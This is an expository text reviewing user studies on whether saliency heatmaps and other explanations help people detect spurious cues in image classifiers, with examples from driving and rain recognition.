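A shortcut is harder to notice when it has no obvious location in the image. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on an artificial cue: a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Only some participants knew that the classifier might be using such a cue.

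The heatmaps in this study came from SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, so the results may not apply to Grad-CAM. For networks that relied on a cue, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with heatmaps, whether or not people had been warned. The median fell to 2 only among people who had both a warning and TCAV scores, which name the concept being tested. The paper rightly concludes that people without a warning never conclusively rejected a faulty network, but the heatmaps did seem to make them less sure of it, which might prompt a closer look in practice.

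False alarms were also a problem. On dog photographs with a tag added, the similarity between SmoothGrad's heatmaps and a map marking only the tag was 0.76 for a network that relied on the tag and 0.73 for one that did not. Someone who suspected that either network relied on the tag would therefore have seen apparent confirmation in its heatmaps.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also from 2022, has a more optimistic subtitle, which suggests that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. But the paper offers a way to score explanation methods and does not test whether people notice the cues.

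A newer example in *Introduction to Computer Vision* shows that a shortcut can be easy to see when it has a fixed position. A network trained with a marker in the corner of one class's images classified 98 per cent of marked test images correctly and 63 per cent of clean ones. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell in that corner for every marked image and for 92 per cent of the clean ones, where the corner was empty. Someone who saw the empty corner highlighted in image after image might well become suspicious without any warning. The textbook, however, says that such tools reveal a shortcut "only if you know to check".

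### Why the results differ

Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps for images in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*. Of the 47 that included a condition without heatmaps, 55.3 per cent found a benefit, 70.2 per cent found no effect and 29.8 per cent found that heatmaps made people perform worse. The figures overlap because many studies found different effects in different conditions. The choice of heatmap method made little difference, so replacing Grad-CAM with a successor is unlikely to change these results much.

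The task mattered more. When people had to classify the image themselves, heatmaps usually helped only if the network was right, presumably because they drew attention to the correct object. Heatmaps usually helped people work out what the network was doing only if it was wrong. This second result fits the doctor and nurse example, where the aim was to diagnose known errors. Together, the results make heatmaps less promising for a safety driver who has to decide at a glance whether to believe the label, because the driver doesn't know in advance whether the network is right.

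An engineer who suspects that a classifier uses snow can collect pictures with and without snow and compare their heatmaps. Without a suspicion, the engineer has to notice a pattern among thousands of plausible-looking maps, and may never see an image that contains the cue. But a suspicion can also mislead, as the false alarms show, so it needs a check that doesn't depend on the heatmap. In the doctor and nurse study, that check was to change the training data and test the network again.

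### User studies with driving images

Few user studies have tested explanations of driving classifiers, and most of those tested something other than heatmaps. *Explaining vision-based driving models* (Zablocki, 2025) describes an experiment with a classifier that decides whether a car can turn right. The classifier was flawed because obstacles on both sides of the road influenced its answer, and the participants did not know this. One group of 20 people saw no explanations, and another 20 saw counterfactual images, which are versions of the scene edited just enough to change the classifier's answer. The first group correctly predicted the classifier's answers 52 per cent of the time, and nobody in it found the flaw. The second group predicted them correctly 70 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent of its members found the flaw.

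A later method, GIFT, turns many such edits into written statements, like "dense traffic in left lane", and checks each one by adding or removing what it describes and seeing whether the classifier's answer changes. All participants who were shown these statements found the flaw, but the statements nearly describe the flaw itself.

Zablocki rates heatmaps low on interpretability, but the experiment had no heatmap group. A heatmap might have shown this flaw quite well, because traffic on the left has a clear location. If the map for "cannot turn right" highlighted the left lane, most drivers would find that odd.

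Other driving studies concern passengers. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) examines how errors in a car's video and audio explanations affect comfort and reliance, and *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) has people judge written answers about five driving scenes. Both are relevant to designing explanations for passengers, but neither shows whether an engineer using CAM would find a fault in a scene classifier.

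### What a person can learn from a rain heatmap

A heatmap may not show which cue a classifier uses to recognise rain. If the map is bright on the road, the classifier may be using reflections, spray, darker asphalt or the glow of brake lights, which all appear there. If it relies on haze or dull colours, the whole frame may be bright, and the map then rules out almost no cues.

Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars (2021), in *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations*, found this problem in classifiers that detect computer-generated faces. The heatmap covered nearly the whole picture and confused people, probably because the network was using fine texture that humans can barely see. To study the effect, they added two cues to one class of face photographs, a faint pattern of darker rows and a small white square. A vision transformer learned the pattern and did not use the square. When they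 smoothed the images to remove the pattern, the model's attention moved to the square, and accuracy fell only from 100 to 99.8 per cent.

Their solution is to train networks on cues that people can see. This seems reasonable for faces, but it could make weather classification worse, because fine streaks of rain and the texture of a wet road are legitimate evidence. The smoothing would make the heatmap easier to understand by removing some of the evidence the classifier should use.

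A rain heatmap is more useful as the start of an investigation, which is how the team used heatmaps with the doctors and nurses. If the heatmap highlights the road, an engineer can list what is different about roads in the rain and test each item separately. The additional labels for BDD100K record precipitation and reflections as separate attributes, so the engineer could compare the rain scores of dry scenes with and without reflections, ideally at the same time of day. If reflections alone raise the score, they are a cue the classifier uses, and it will probably mistake a freshly washed street for a rainy one.
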